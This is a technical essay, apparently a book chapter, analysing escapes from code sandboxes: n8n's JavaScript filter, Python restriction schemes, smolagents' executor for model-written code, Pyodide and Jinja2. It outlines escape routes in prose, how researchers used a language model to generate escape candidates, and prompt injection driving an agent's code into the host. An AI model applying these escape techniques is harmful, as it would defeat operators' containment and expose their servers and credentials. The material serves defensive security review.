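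This flaw is CVE-2026-27577. OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.4 under the newest version of CVSS and 9.9 under an older one. The attacker needed an account with permission to edit workflows, unless a second flaw, such as the one in n8n's public forms, let a visitor supply the expression.

The nine January fixes didn't stop the attack because they checked for other things. One checked for uses of `this`, which the attack didn't contain. Another examined property names computed at runtime, but the attack wrote its property names out in full. A third used a list of forbidden properties that didn't include the one the attack used. Once VariablePolyfill had left the name unchanged, no later check tested whether a variable came from n8n's data or from Node.

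Cohen and Fogel write that the fixes "never executed", which is slightly too strong, since a check can run and find nothing that is on its list. The distinction matters for the repair because adding the missing property to the list would have blocked this attack but left the unrewritten name available for another attack.

The developers' precaution against incomplete rules also failed. The last branch of VariablePolyfill called `assertNever`, a function commonly used in TypeScript, the typed form of JavaScript that n8n uses, to make the compiler report an error if a programmer forgets a case. But the library that described the syntax tree had left SpreadElement out of the relevant group of types, so the compiler reported no error. When the program ran and met a spread, `assertNever` returned `true` instead of throwing an error, which would have made the attacker's expression fail.

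Cohen and Fogel reported the flaw on 7 February. On 25 February n8n added a rule for `SpreadElement` and put `process` and three other names on a list of blocked identifiers. Cohen and Fogel describe n8n's team as quick and competent throughout, so carelessness is unlikely to explain what followed.

### Another unrewritten name in July

In July the security firm Security Joes found a way around the February fix. The Hacker News (2026) reports that VariablePolyfill's branch for arrow functions did nothing, so a name that formed the whole body of an arrow function was not rewritten. To use the object they obtained, the researchers also had to read a forbidden property, so they passed its name as a string to a built-in function that reads properties. n8n's check missed this because it examined only property lookups, and the syntax tree contained a function call and a string instead.

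Security Joes said of these two gaps, "Neither was covered by tests." n8n fixed the flaw on 22 July, a week after the report, and rated its severity 8.7. Rapid7 lists the flaw under the number it later received, *CVE-2026-72765*.

### What 25 out of 72 measures

Cohen and Fogel propose measuring a filter's weakness by the share of syntax node types it handles. They counted 72 node types in ESTree, the usual specification for JavaScript syntax trees, and found that VariablePolyfill handled 25 of them, or 35%.

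An auditor can use the 47 as a list of things to check, but Cohen and Fogel had confirmed only one of them, SpreadElement, as a vulnerability. They state that they had not individually tested the other 46. Many probably pose no danger. Import and export declarations, for example, can't appear inside a function, and n8n compiles every expression into one. Cohen and Fogel rated 31 of the 47 as low severity and two as critical.

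The researchers' ranking also underrated arrow functions, which were among the 47 but not in the critical group. The researchers had used one in December, and Security Joes' escape later depended on one.

A node type can be unsafe even when the filter has a rule for it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85165* (2026) describes a flaw from September in which names still reached Node's globals from several positions, including switch cases and spreads. Cohen and Fogel had counted SwitchCase as handled, and n8n had added its rule for SpreadElement six months earlier. Some node types have several places where a name can appear, and a rule may cover one but miss another. Counting these places would be more informative than counting node types, but it would take longer.

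### Using a language model to look for gaps

Cohen and Fogel found the spread escape with help from a language model. They compared VariablePolyfill's rules with the specification, used the model to write candidate expressions for the node types the rules didn't handle, and tested them against the sandbox. They estimate that covering all 47 types this way takes hours rather than months.

The estimate is plausible because the task suits a model well. The list of types is finite, and a test run shows at once whether a candidate worked, so wrong guesses waste little time. But the only result a reader can rely on is one confirmed escape. The paper doesn't report how many candidates were tried or failed, or compare the model with a person working alone. It is also inconsistent about what was tested, since it describes the researchers testing candidates for each unhandled type but elsewhere lists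 the remaining 46 types as still awaiting individual testing.

Cohen and Fogel conclude that the tedium of finding a filter's gaps no longer protects it. Developers can run the same search before a release without writing any attacks. A test could define a harmless global variable called `canary`, put that name everywhere JavaScript allows one, and fail if any expression returns the variable's value. This would have caught the February and July names and probably most of September's. It wouldn't find an attack that goes through permitted functions, as the second half of Security Joes' escape did.

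### Is the design beyond repair?

Cohen and Fogel call this kind of filter "unfixable". Their argument has four premises:

1. The filter lists what it must deal with and lets everything else through.
2. JavaScript keeps gaining syntax, so the list falls further behind.
3. An attacker needs only one omission.
4. Omissions have become cheap to find.

The second premise is the weakest. `with` has been in JavaScript since the 1990s, arrow functions since 2015 and object spread since 2018, so n8n's filter missed syntax that already existed. A parser also rejects syntax it doesn't recognise, so a new construct can't reach the engine until n8n updates its parser. The set of built-in functions, however, does grow without n8n's involvement. The February and July attacks loaded modules with a function that has been in Node only since 2024.

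With only 72 node types to handle, a patient team could add the missing ones, but other flaws suggest a deeper problem. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* describes an expression that could overwrite the function n8n used to check property names. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes a flaw that let an expression replace a standard JavaScript function n8n called when generating code, so that code generated later contained the attacker's instructions.

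| Flaw | What went wrong | Would a correct rule for every name have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25049, second escape | A permitted function altered prototypes | No |
| CVE-2026-27577 | n8n left a name in a spread unrewritten | Yes |
| CVE-2026-72765 | n8n left a name in an arrow function unrewritten, and a built-in function read a forbidden property | Yes, though the second gap would have remained |
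| CVE-2026-85165 | n8n left names in several other positions unrewritten | Yes |
| CVE-2026-86076 | An expression overwrote the check on property names | No |
| CVE-2026-86083 | An expression replaced a function that n8n used to generate code | No |

The rows marked "No" support Cohen and Fogel's conclusion better than their coverage figure does. In those cases, the filter shared its built-in objects with the code it filtered, so an expression could change objects the filter relied on. Freezing the built-ins, as the ses sandbox does, would address some of this. AlHamdan and Staicu's search found no escape from ses, so calling every sandbox of this general kind "unfixable" is too strong. The word seems about right for n8n's design, which compiled nearly the whole language against the host's own objects.

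Cohen and Fogel support their claim with Java's SecurityManager, which they say Oracle deprecated because its approach could not be made sound. The SecurityManager resembles n8n's sandbox in its years of escapes and patches, but it checked permissions before Java's libraries performed sensitive operations and didn't filter the syntax of programs. Oracle also had more mundane reasons to deprecate it in 2021, since browsers no longer ran the applets it was designed for, few server applications used it, and it was expensive to maintain. Java's history shows that a well-funded team can struggle for decades with an in-process sandbox, but it doesn't show whether a syntax filter could work.

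### Permitting a small language instead

Cohen and Fogel propose replacing the denylist with an allowlist. The developers would permit only the node types that workflows need and reject every expression that contains any other. New syntax would then be blocked until the developers chose to allow it.

The greeting expression needs only names and property lookups. A filter that permitted only those, along with text, numbers and comparisons, would have rejected all the published attacks on VariablePolyfill, but it would also reject a great many legitimate workflows. Picking the unpaid invoices out of a list normally takes an arrow function and a function call, so a vendor who asked customers what they needed would almost certainly permit both. Security Joes' escape used those same two features. An allowlist for a product like n8n therefore offers less protection than one might expect. Cohen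 and Fogel accept that an attacker may find a dangerous combination within the permitted syntax, and they recommend separate isolation as well.

Even a very restricted syntax didn't protect expr-eval, a library that reached many applications through LangChain.js. It accepts only its own small language for mathematics, not general JavaScript, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-12735* (2025), an attacker could run arbitrary code by giving the evaluator a specially made set of variables. Sarvepalli and Metcalf's note for CERT/CC, the US vulnerability centre, reports that the patch introduced an allowlist of functions that a formula may call and made developers register any others.

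Cohen and Fogel list expr-eval as an "allowlist evaluator" and also count it as evidence against denylists. It is poor evidence against them, because expr-eval used an allowlist for its syntax but not for its functions, and the attack went through the functions. The attack also needed special variables, so an application that let users write formulas but supplied the variables itself was harder to attack this way. The number of applications that contained expr-eval therefore overstates the number in danger.

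A list of permitted functions can still allow too much. SCI, an interpreter for the language Clojure, lets a developer choose which functions the code may use, but its author, Borkent, now considers it unsafe as a sandbox in JavaScript programs. *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* explains that one of the default functions, meant for reading items from a list, can read any property of any JavaScript value. Code can use it to reach the Function constructor. A small evaluator therefore needs limits on its syntax, on the functions it can call, and on what those functions can do with the values they receive.

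A calculator's evaluator can meet these conditions if it accepts and returns only numbers. For most products that need arithmetic, this is a better choice than filtered JavaScript, but the library also needs to be actively maintained. Docker's *Security that strengthens the ecosystem* describes expr-eval as unmaintained, and Docker's engineers contributed a change to LangChain.js that replaced expr-eval with another library.

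### n8n's new engine

Cohen and Fogel's paper, dated September 2026, describes n8n as it was in March, when expressions still depended on the tournament filter. n8n's *Expression engine* documents a new default for the server, called `vm`, which runs each expression in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine's heap. Despite its name, the new engine doesn't use Node's `vm` module. The engine became the default in version 2.35.0, which n8n's *Changelog* dates to 18 August, and in 1.123.73 for customers on the older release line. n8n now calls the previous engine `legacy`, describes it as running expressions "without isolation", and plans to remove it.

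In an isolate, an unrewritten name can't refer to Node's `process` object, because Node's objects are in a different heap. The developers kept the syntax-tree checks as an additional layer. According to their description, reproduced in Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, the engine gives each isolate 128 MB of memory, stops an expression after five seconds, and fetches data only on demand. For the greeting expression, the isolate first receives the names of the record's fields, and the host sends the language and the matching greeting when the code reads them.

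That exchange of data needs a bridge between the two heaps, which has already had a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026), published on 22 July, describes an expression that used access to an array's elements to obtain one of the host's built-in objects and alter its prototype. The known consequence was that an attacker could stop n8n from working, which is much less serious than running commands. But a host object had still crossed the boundary, much as in vm2's escapes, and the isolate runs inside the host process, which also holds n8n's keys.

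The September flaws are evidence in favour of the change. According to Lutra Security's record, CVE-2026-86083 allowed code execution in the old engine but did not affect the new one. However, the new engine has only been tested for a few months, and researchers had much longer to study the filter.

n8n has also added something close to Cohen and Fogel's minimal syntax. From version 2.43.0 it can evaluate simple expressions directly if they use only a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values. The option is off by default, and anything more complicated still goes to the main engine. Honest authors keep their arrow functions that way, but so does an attacker, and the isolate remains the actual barrier.

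Anyone who runs n8n should check the version and confirm that `N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE` is set to `vm`, because an old configuration may still select `legacy`. The workflow editor also evaluates expressions in the user's browser to show a preview. A separate setting, `N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE_FRONTEND`, controls the editor's engine and still selects the old one by default, so a malicious expression in a shared workflow could interfere with the page of a colleague who opens it. From version 2.41.0, n8n offers an isolated engine for the editor, `quickjs`, and strongly recommends it.

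## Restricting Python inside the application process

n8n also lets users write workflow steps in Python, the language that most model-written code uses. The obvious way to confine such code is to take away the dangerous names. A developer can pass it to `exec` with an empty set of built-in functions, after which `open` and `import` fail. This catches honest mistakes, but removing a name doesn't remove the thing it refers to:

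```python
import math
menu = {"root": math.sqrt}
del math

menu["root"](9)   # 3.0: the name is gone, but the function still works
```

In this example, the developer's own dictionary left a second route to the function. Python itself has many such routes built in.

### Python's object graph

Numbers, functions, classes and modules are all objects in Python, and their attributes lead to other objects. Together they form a graph, with objects as points and attributes as arrows. These arrows matter most to a sandbox:

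- Every value leads to its class.
- Every class leads to its parent, and eventually to `object`, the ancestor of all classes. From there, code can find classes that the process has already loaded, including ones from libraries that the code never imported.
- A class leads to its methods, and a method written in Python leads to the global names of the file that defined it.
- Those global names include every module that the file imported.
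- An error leads to a record of the function calls in progress when it occurred, and each record leads to the variables of the function concerned.

A formula given only the number 3 can still reach the number's class, and through it all the other classes. Some library in the process has probably imported a module that starts programs, in which case the formula can reach that module too. Deleting the module's name from the formula's namespace removes only one of the routes to it.

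Python code run through `exec` shares every built-in class with the host process, whereas JavaScript code in a `vm` context gets its own `Array` and `Function`. A Python sandbox therefore has to block escape paths through objects that the application is using.

### rexec and pysandbox

Python's developers first tried to solve this within the language. The Python 1.4 manual, from the 1990s, explains restricted execution with the example of Grail, a web browser that ran small Python programs from anywhere on the internet. Trusted code could create a "padded cell" for such a program and choose its contents. The `rexec` module provided the cell, and the interpreter blocked code inside it from accessing certain revealing attributes. Python 2.2 then reworked classes and gave built-in values many new attributes, which allowed escapes that the developers could not easily prevent. They disabled `rexec`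 in Python 2.3, in 2003, and left it out of Python 3.

Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, made another attempt, this time from outside the interpreter. In 2010 a developer called Tav had challenged others to break a small sandbox that hid sensitive attributes, and they quickly did. Stinner added more protections and released the result as pysandbox that June. It used an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes (Stinner, 2011, *Python jails*).

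In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) writes that three months after the release, someone found a way for sandboxed code to change the dictionary holding Python's built-in functions, and so tamper with the functions that guarded the sandbox. Stinner blocked the ordinary ways of deleting a dictionary entry, but someone then changed the same dictionary through its initialisation method. Months later, Stinner removed the time limit because it could not interrupt long calculations in functions written in C.

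In autumn 2013 a security challenge exposed two more holes in less than a day. One used the records of function calls attached to an error to reach the application's own variables. The other used `compile`, which turns source text into runnable code. When the text contains a syntax error, Python prints the faulty line from the file named as the text's source. Sandboxed code could name any file on the disk and read it one line at a time from the error messages.

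Stinner closed the `compile` hole by blocking `compile`, but he regarded the hole as proof that nobody can put a sandbox inside CPython, the standard Python interpreter. One hole can't prove that much, but his argument about size is stronger. pysandbox depended on the whole interpreter behaving safely, and two of the interpreter's source directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. The people who wrote the code for printing syntax errors had no reason to think of it as part of a security barrier.

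He also found that the protections made Python nearly useless. Sandboxed code could not delete a dictionary entry, and the application could not safely share its objects with that code. He wrote that pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. vm2's maintainers, by contrast, kept the shared objects.

Before giving up, Stinner had begun a version that ran the code in a child process. Memory and time limits then worked, and a crash no longer took down the application. But a child process has the same file and network access as its parent unless the operating system restricts it, so he finally advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), another core developer, went further in his reply, *The pysandbox project is broken*, saying that platform-level mechanisms such as Linux containers were the only ones he trusted even "remotely".

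### What RestrictedPython promises

RestrictedPython is older than pysandbox and still receives updates. It grew out of Zope, a system for building websites, where administrators write short scripts through the browser. Plone is a content management system built on Zope, and its *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* page describes how Plone compiles these scripts specially and checks every function call against a security manager.

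The library replaces Python's `compile` with a function called `compile_restricted`. It parses the script, rejects syntax outside a permitted subset, and rewrites what remains so that sensitive operations pass through functions supplied by the application:

```python
# What the script's author wrote
order.total

# What RestrictedPython compiles, simplified
_getattr_(order, "total")
```

The application's `_getattr_` can then allow or refuse each lookup while the script runs. RestrictedPython also rejects attribute names that begin with an underscore. Most of Python's internal attributes have such names, so this removes many of the arrows in the graph.

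RestrictedPython's documentation warns that `compile_restricted` is not a sufficient sandbox on its own, because compiled scripts can still call libraries. The developer also has to choose the built-in functions, decide which modules a script may import, and supply the guards, since a careless guard leaves little protection even if the library is sound.

RestrictedPython's maintainers promise less than many users probably assume. On the front page of the documentation, they describe it as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment", then add that it helps to define a trusted environment and execute untrusted code inside it. The two statements are consistent only if the developer accepts responsibility for the environment.

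RestrictedPython itself has also had flaws. Its underscore rule did not block access to stack frames, Python's records of running calls, because their attributes have ordinary names. This allowed code to escape the sandbox (CVE-2023-37271). In January 2025 the maintainers withdrew support for `except*`, a new form of error handling, because a bug in CPython made it unsafe (CVE-2025-22153). A maintainer had deliberately added `except*` to the list of allowed syntax, but the list could not ensure that the interpreter handled it correctly.

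### Error objects in n8n's Python node

n8n's current Python node also checks a script's syntax tree before running it. By default it forbids all imports and removes 22 built-in functions, among them `open` and `getattr`, which reads an attribute whose name is given as a string. In January 2026 JFrog published an escape from it, CVE-2026-0863, with a severity score of 8.5.

The first gap was in text formatting. Python's formatter can look up attributes, so a pattern such as `{0.total}` inserts an order's total into a sentence. The lookup happens inside the formatter, so the syntax tree contains only a string. This let a script read objects the filter was supposed to hide, including n8n's own security settings. The script couldn't call functions it found this way, because formatting returns only text.

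Error objects supplied the missing step. Since version 3.10, Python has attached the object concerned to the error that it raises for a missing attribute, so that it can suggest a correct spelling:

```python
try:
    order.discount         # orders have no such attribute
except AttributeError as error:
    error.obj is order     # True from Python 3.10 onwards
```

If the formatter reaches a hidden object but can't find the next attribute, the error contains the hidden object. The script can catch the error and use the object without performing a lookup that the filter could detect. JFrog's researchers followed references from that object to Python's import machinery and ran a system command.

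JFrog presents the escape as an example of language changes undermining a filter. That is true of `rexec` but less true here, because the attribute already existed when the developers wrote the filter. Python 3.10 came out in 2021, and n8n introduced this way of running Python in 2025. RestrictedPython had already fixed a leak through the same attribute in September 2024 (CVE-2024-47532). Anyone building a Python filter should at least test it against the vulnerabilities that older projects have fixed.

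The attacker's access depended on how n8n was set to run Python. In internal mode, n8n runs Python in a child process on its main server. NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* warns of a full takeover in this mode, which confirms that a child process with its parent's rights offers limited protection. In external mode, the Python code runs in a separate container beside the main one, and the same escape leaves the attacker inside that container.

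A second escape from the Python node followed in February, after the first had been fixed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) notes that `N8N_RUNNERS_MODE` defaults to `internal`, although JFrog describes external as the recommended mode. A third escape came in June, and INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 1.123.48, 2.21.8 and 2.22.4 as the fixed versions in *CVE-2026-49444* (2026). An operator who lets users write Python should set the mode to `external` explicitly. An attacker who gets into the container may still see the data that n8n sends there, but not the key that protects the stored credentials, if the operator has kept that key out of the container.

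### An interpreter written for model code

smolagents, a library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, lets a language model act by writing short Python programs. Its local executor never gives the whole program to Python. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes how it works:

1. The executor parses the model's program into a syntax tree.
2. It walks through the tree and carries out each operation itself, raising an error at any operation that its developers have not defined.
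3. When it meets an import, it checks the module against a list that the application's developer has authorised.
4. It counts the operations and stops the program when the count reaches a limit.

This gives the executor more control than n8n's filter, since it can inspect every value as it appears. Later versions also check each returned value for dangerous functions and modules. But the values are still ordinary Python objects, with all the arrows described above. When the program calls a function from an authorised library, Python runs that function at full speed with the rights of the host process, and the operation limit does not cover what happens inside the function. Hugging Face gives the example of an image library, which a program could use to save thousands of pictures and fill the disk.

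The published escapes follow from this design:

| Flaw | Published | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | July 2025 | Authorised modules and functions led to code execution on the host |
| CVE-2025-9959 | September 2025 | The executor did not fully check attributes with double underscores |
| CVE-2026-4963 | March 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-9959 was incomplete |

GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes how researchers bypassed an executor that had both static and dynamic checks. In version 1.21.0 the maintainers blocked calls to double-underscore methods, whose names Python reserves for internal use. The 2026 flaw affected the executor's separate handlers for function calls, `with` statements and assignments such as `total += 5`. Python carries out the last two by calling double-underscore methods that do not appear in the program, which may explain why checking visible names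 was not enough. n8n's JavaScript filter had a similar weakness because every kind of syntax needed its own correct rule.

The severity of CVE-2026-4963 is hard to judge from its scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) lists 2.1 (low), 6.3 (medium) and 7.5 (high) under three versions of CVSS.

According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an attacker can exploit the executor through prompt injection, as in the hiring tool described earlier, without a poisoned model. Hugging Face had underestimated this danger early in 2025, when it argued that an attack would require a poisoned model, which it considered unlikely with well-known models from trusted providers. It also reported that it had used the executor widely without seeing any damage. This is decent evidence that the executor can handle a model's mistakes, but little evidence that it can withstand deliberate attacks.

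Hugging Face's advice has become much firmer since then. For version 1.25.0, its *Python code executors* still described the local executor as "suitable for running untrusted code", although the company had long acknowledged in its tutorial that it was not completely secure. The reference for version 1.26.0 states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox". On the project page, *smolagents*, Hugging Face tells developers not to use it as a security boundary and recommends Docker containers or the remote services E2B, Blaxel and Modal. Yet the quick demo on the same page creates an agent without selecting any of these options. Developers who copy it will probably get the local executor, which the 2025 tutorial described as the default.

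A developer who keeps the local executor for trusted work can at least keep the list of allowed imports short. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises against extending the list and suggests limiting the model's Python to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools. If an agent needs data from a web service, a purpose-built tool can fetch it from one fixed address. A general web library lets the agent contact anything the server can reach. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2026 flaw of this kind.

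The same list shows that code in a remote executor can also reach the host. In 2025 smolagents loaded results from its remote executor using pickle, a Python data format that can run code when loaded. Code in the remote sandbox could therefore send back a result that ran code on the host. smolagents now uses JSON by default and keeps pickle as an option for users who fully trust the remote side.

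### Pyodide and its host functions

Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. A WebAssembly program can read and write only its own block of memory, and it can affect the outside world only through functions that the embedding program supplies. Python's object graph would be fairly harmless here if every path through it stayed within that memory.

In practice, Pyodide comes with many outside functions. It was designed for web pages, so it has a bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript objects. It also relies on Emscripten, a toolkit that gives compiled C programs substitutes for operating system functions. In a browser, these give code access to the web page, and the browser's restrictions apply. On a server running Node.js, they can give code access to Node's `process` object and to a function that starts programs.

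n8n used Pyodide for its Python node before it built the one that JFrog attacked. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, found that n8n had blocked Python's usual function for running system commands, the JavaScript bridge and one path to JavaScript's constructors. It had left open Python's interface for calling C functions, which led to the same system command by another name. It had also left open an internal Pyodide function that could run code where n8n's replacements did not apply. The flaw, CVE-2025-68668, has a score of 9.9.

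Grist, an open-source spreadsheet with Python formulas, had much the same problem. *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026) describes three ways out of Grist's Pyodide sandbox. One followed Python's object graph to built-in functions that Grist had hidden, another called C functions, and the third used an Emscripten function that runs JavaScript in the host. If someone opened a malicious spreadsheet, its author could run programs on the server. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026) states that Pyodide on Node "does not have a useful sandbox barrier".

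Tokarev warns that such an escape on a hosted service could expose many customers at once. The flaw affected servers whose operators had selected Pyodide. Grist's own hosted service was not affected because it used gVisor, a stronger sandbox that Grist had long recommended for production.

From version 1.7.9, Grist runs Pyodide under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that denies access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator grants it. Grist did this instead of trying to close the three routes one by one. Python code may still reach JavaScript, but that JavaScript can do much less. An operator can switch Deno off with `GRIST_PYODIDE_SKIP_DENO=1`, which brings back the original danger.

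Deno doesn't protect anything valuable that is inside the same runtime as the untrusted code. The project mcp-run-python offered language models a tool for running Python, using Pyodide under Deno. NVD's *CVE-2026-25905 Detail* explains that the Python code could use Pyodide's interfaces to change the JavaScript around it, including the server that provided the tool. In GitLab's example, an attacker replaces a tool for reading files with one that also sends their contents elsewhere, while the server appears to work normally. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* lists a second flaw, in which Deno's network permissions were broad enough to let Python code contact services on the same machine. The maintainers have archived the project, so neither flaw is likely to be fixed.

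Anyone using Pyodide on a server should therefore run it alone in a JavaScript runtime, start a fresh runtime for each user, and deny that runtime, from outside, access to files, programs and the network. smolagents offered Pyodide with Deno up to version 1.25.0, but the reference for 1.26.0 no longer lists it.

### Choosing among the four approaches

None of these approaches is enough by itself to contain code from strangers on a server that holds keys. Three of them can still be useful for people who already have wide access or as an extra layer inside a worker.

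| Approach | What it checks | When | What has failed | What it is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding names and attributes: rexec, pysandbox | Which built-in functions and attributes code can use | While the code runs | Error records, changes to shared dictionaries, and built-in functions with unexpected side effects | Catching accidents in a team's own formulas; both projects are abandoned |
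| Checking syntax before compilation: RestrictedPython, n8n's Python node | Permitted syntax, names and imports; RestrictedPython also checks attribute lookups | Before the code runs, and during it where guards exist | Lookups hidden in text formatting, objects attached to errors, and a bug in CPython | Short scripts by trusted administrators, or an extra layer inside a worker |
| Walking the syntax tree: smolagents' local executor | Each operation, import and returned value | While the code runs | Authorised modules, double-underscore attributes and an incomplete fix | Catching a model's mistakes during development, or an extra layer inside a worker |
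| Compiling Python to WebAssembly: Pyodide | Memory access, and calls to the functions that the host supplies | While the code runs | Bridges to JavaScript and C functions that led to the host | Running users' code in their own browsers, or on a server in a separate runtime with almost no permissions |

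## How Jinja2 templates reach Python and what the Jinja2 sandbox blocks

Jinja2 turns every template into Python code and runs it in the host process, where the template's expressions work on the application's own objects. A template can therefore do more than its syntax suggests, even though it can't import a Python module or open a file by name.

### From template to Python function

When an application loads a template, Jinja2 parses it, writes an equivalent Python function and compiles that function with Python's own compiler. Rendering the template means calling the function with the application's data. Suppose an order confirmation contains this line:

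`Total: {{ order.total() }}`

Simplified, the generated function does the following:

```python
order = context.resolve("order")               # find the name in the supplied data
method = environment.getattr(order, "total")   # read the attribute
yield "Total: "
yield str(context.call(method))                # call it and insert the result
```

In the first step, a template can look up only the values that the application supplied and a few Jinja2 helpers, such as `range`, so a template that mentions `open` gets an undefined value instead of Python's function for opening files. Jinja2's ordinary environment has no such limit on the later steps. `environment.getattr` reads any attribute the template names, or tries the name as a dictionary key if there is no such attribute, and `context.call` calls any function it receives.

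A template that can read any attribute and call any function can run arbitrary code. An expression can follow Python's object graph from any value, even a number written in the template, to a function that starts a program, so this works even if the application passes nothing to the template.

Jinja2's maintainer doesn't consider it a flaw that unsandboxed templates can reach Python, but someone registered it as a vulnerability. Debian's *CVE-2019-8341* records the objection that nobody should use untrusted templates without sandboxing. Debian rates the entry as unimportant but still marks version 3.1.6 as vulnerable, because there is nothing to fix. A scanner that uses this data may therefore flag an up-to-date Jinja2, and upgrading won't clear the warning.

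Jinja2's sandbox is off by default for backwards compatibility, according to an entry about the automation platform StackStorm in releasealert.dev's *pallets/jinja*. Before version 3.6.0, StackStorm rendered templates without the sandbox, and those templates could run system commands.

### The three environments

An environment is the Jinja2 object that holds the settings and compiles templates. The ordinary class is `Environment`, and the two sandboxed classes change what happens when a template looks up an attribute or calls a function. Jinja2's source code, reproduced in config-ninja's *jinja2.sandbox*, shows these differences:

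| | `Environment` | `SandboxedEnvironment` | `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an attribute | No check | Blocks names that begin with an underscore and some internal attributes of Python objects | The same, and blocks methods that change lists, dictionaries, sets and deques (double-ended lists) |
| Calling a function | No check | Blocks functions that the developer has marked as unsafe | The same |
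| Formatting a string | Python's own formatter | A formatter that applies the sandbox's attribute checks | The same |
| Length of a `range` | Unlimited | At most 100,000 items | The same |

The sandbox makes these checks at each lookup and call, so a template with a forbidden expression can compile without an error. If the template reads a forbidden attribute, it gets an undefined value, which by default prints as an empty string. Jinja2 raises a `SecurityError` only if the template tries to do something more with the value, such as calling it.

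The sandbox restricts calls much less than it restricts attribute access. A template may call any function it can reach unless a developer has marked that function as unsafe. The sandbox doesn't check dictionary lookups, so a template can read every entry in a dictionary it receives, including one under a key such as `_internal_note`.

`ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` protects data that the application will use again after rendering. Without it, a template could add an item to an order, and the application might then save the change. The class blocks methods by name, using a list that was incomplete for years. Jinja's *Changes* shows that the developers added `clear` and `pop` for lists only in December 2024. The class also doesn't protect the application's own objects, whose methods can still modify data.

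For templates that users write, the immutable class is the better default, because a template that produces text rarely needs to change its data:

```python
from jinja2 import StrictUndefined
from jinja2.sandbox import ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment

env = ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment(undefined=StrictUndefined)
user_template = "Order {{ order.number }} costs {{ order.total }}."
order = {"number": 1042, "total": "30.00"}   # a new dictionary of plain values

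try:
    text = env.from_string(user_template).render(order=order)
except Exception:
    text = "This template could not be rendered."
# Result: Order 1042 costs 30.00.
```

`StrictUndefined` makes Jinja2 raise an error when a template prints an undefined value, so a blocked attribute doesn't go unnoticed. The `except` clause is broad because a user's template can fail in many ways, such as a spelling mistake or division by zero.

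### Four repairs to string formatting

The sandbox's best-known flaws all involve string formatting, which JFrog also used in its escape from n8n's Python node. A template could call a string's `format` method and have Python read attributes that the sandbox would have blocked if the template had read them directly.

Ronacher (2016), who wrote Jinja2, explained the problem in *Be Careful with Python's New-Style String Format* on the day he released the first fix. He admitted that he hadn't realised how serious the problem was until earlier that day. In his example, a web application lets a user choose the format of a log message and passes an event object to the formatter. The user can then write a format string that goes through the event object to the global variables of the file that defined it, and prints the application's secret key. Ronacher considered the danger much smaller when the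 formatter receives only simple built-in values.

| Flaw | Fixed in | What the sandbox had left open | What the repair did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-10745 | 2.8.1, December 2016 | Attribute lookups inside `format` | Gave `format` the sandbox's own lookups |
| CVE-2019-10906 | 2.10.1, April 2019 | `format_map`, a less common method that does the same job | Treated both methods alike |
| CVE-2024-56326 | 3.1.5, December 2024 | Calls to `format` that a template made indirectly, through a filter | Replaced the method as soon as a template reads it |
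| CVE-2025-27516 | 3.1.6, March 2025 | The `attr` filter, which could return Python's original `format` method | Sent `attr` through the environment's normal lookup |

A filter is a function that a template applies with a vertical bar, as in `{{ name | upper }}`. Attackers could exploit the third flaw only through a filter that calls its argument. None of Jinja2's built-in filters does this, so the flaw affected only applications whose developers had added one. The fourth flaw did not depend on a developer's addition, because it used `attr`, which comes with Jinja2. The December repair had moved the check from the call to the lookup. This dealt with indirect calls, but it required every attribute lookup to go through the check, and `attr` looked up attributes without it.

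The published accounts disagree about how much an attacker gained. For the `format_map` flaw, ecosyste.ms' *Jinja2 sandbox escape via string formatting* gives a score of 8.6, counting only data disclosure, while Jinja2's changelog mentions code execution. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) also describes the `attr` flaw as allowing an attacker to run arbitrary Python code. Formatting returns only text, so leaked secrets are the most direct result. But some Python objects run code when their attributes or items are read, and a leaked key may let an attacker into the server, so it's safest to treat all four flaws as full escapes.

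Cohen and Fogel describe Jinja2's sandbox as a denylist of attributes that fails in the same way as n8n's filter. The comparison is fair, but an allowlist of attributes might not have prevented these flaws. Many developers would have allowed `format` because it is useful, and the later fixes addressed ways around an existing check. Twig, a template engine for PHP, had a comparable problem even though its sandbox uses an allowlist of methods. According to Symfony's *Twig 3.26.0 released*, the sandbox checked conversions of objects to text only in certain types of syntax. In other syntax, a template could trigger an object's conversion method even if the allowlist didn't include it.

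A fifth flaw, CVE-2024-56201, was in Jinja2's compiler. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026), it let someone who controlled both a template's text and its filename run Python code, even if the application used the sandbox. The compiler didn't properly escape the filename before putting it into the Python code it generated, which is the same kind of mistake as pasting Ada's name into a template. Version 3.1.5 fixed it. An application that stores users' templates can also avoid the flaw by generating the filenames itself.

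### Advisories from 2026

Jinja2's sandbox appears to have had no new advisories in 2026. Version 3.1.6 was still the newest release in June, and releasealert.dev listed no flaws from 2026, though its list also omits some older ones. The two OSV records just mentioned and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026), which covers the indirect calls to `format`, have 2026 in their identifiers and a publication date of 7 July. But they describe flaws that Jinja2's developers had fixed by March 2025.

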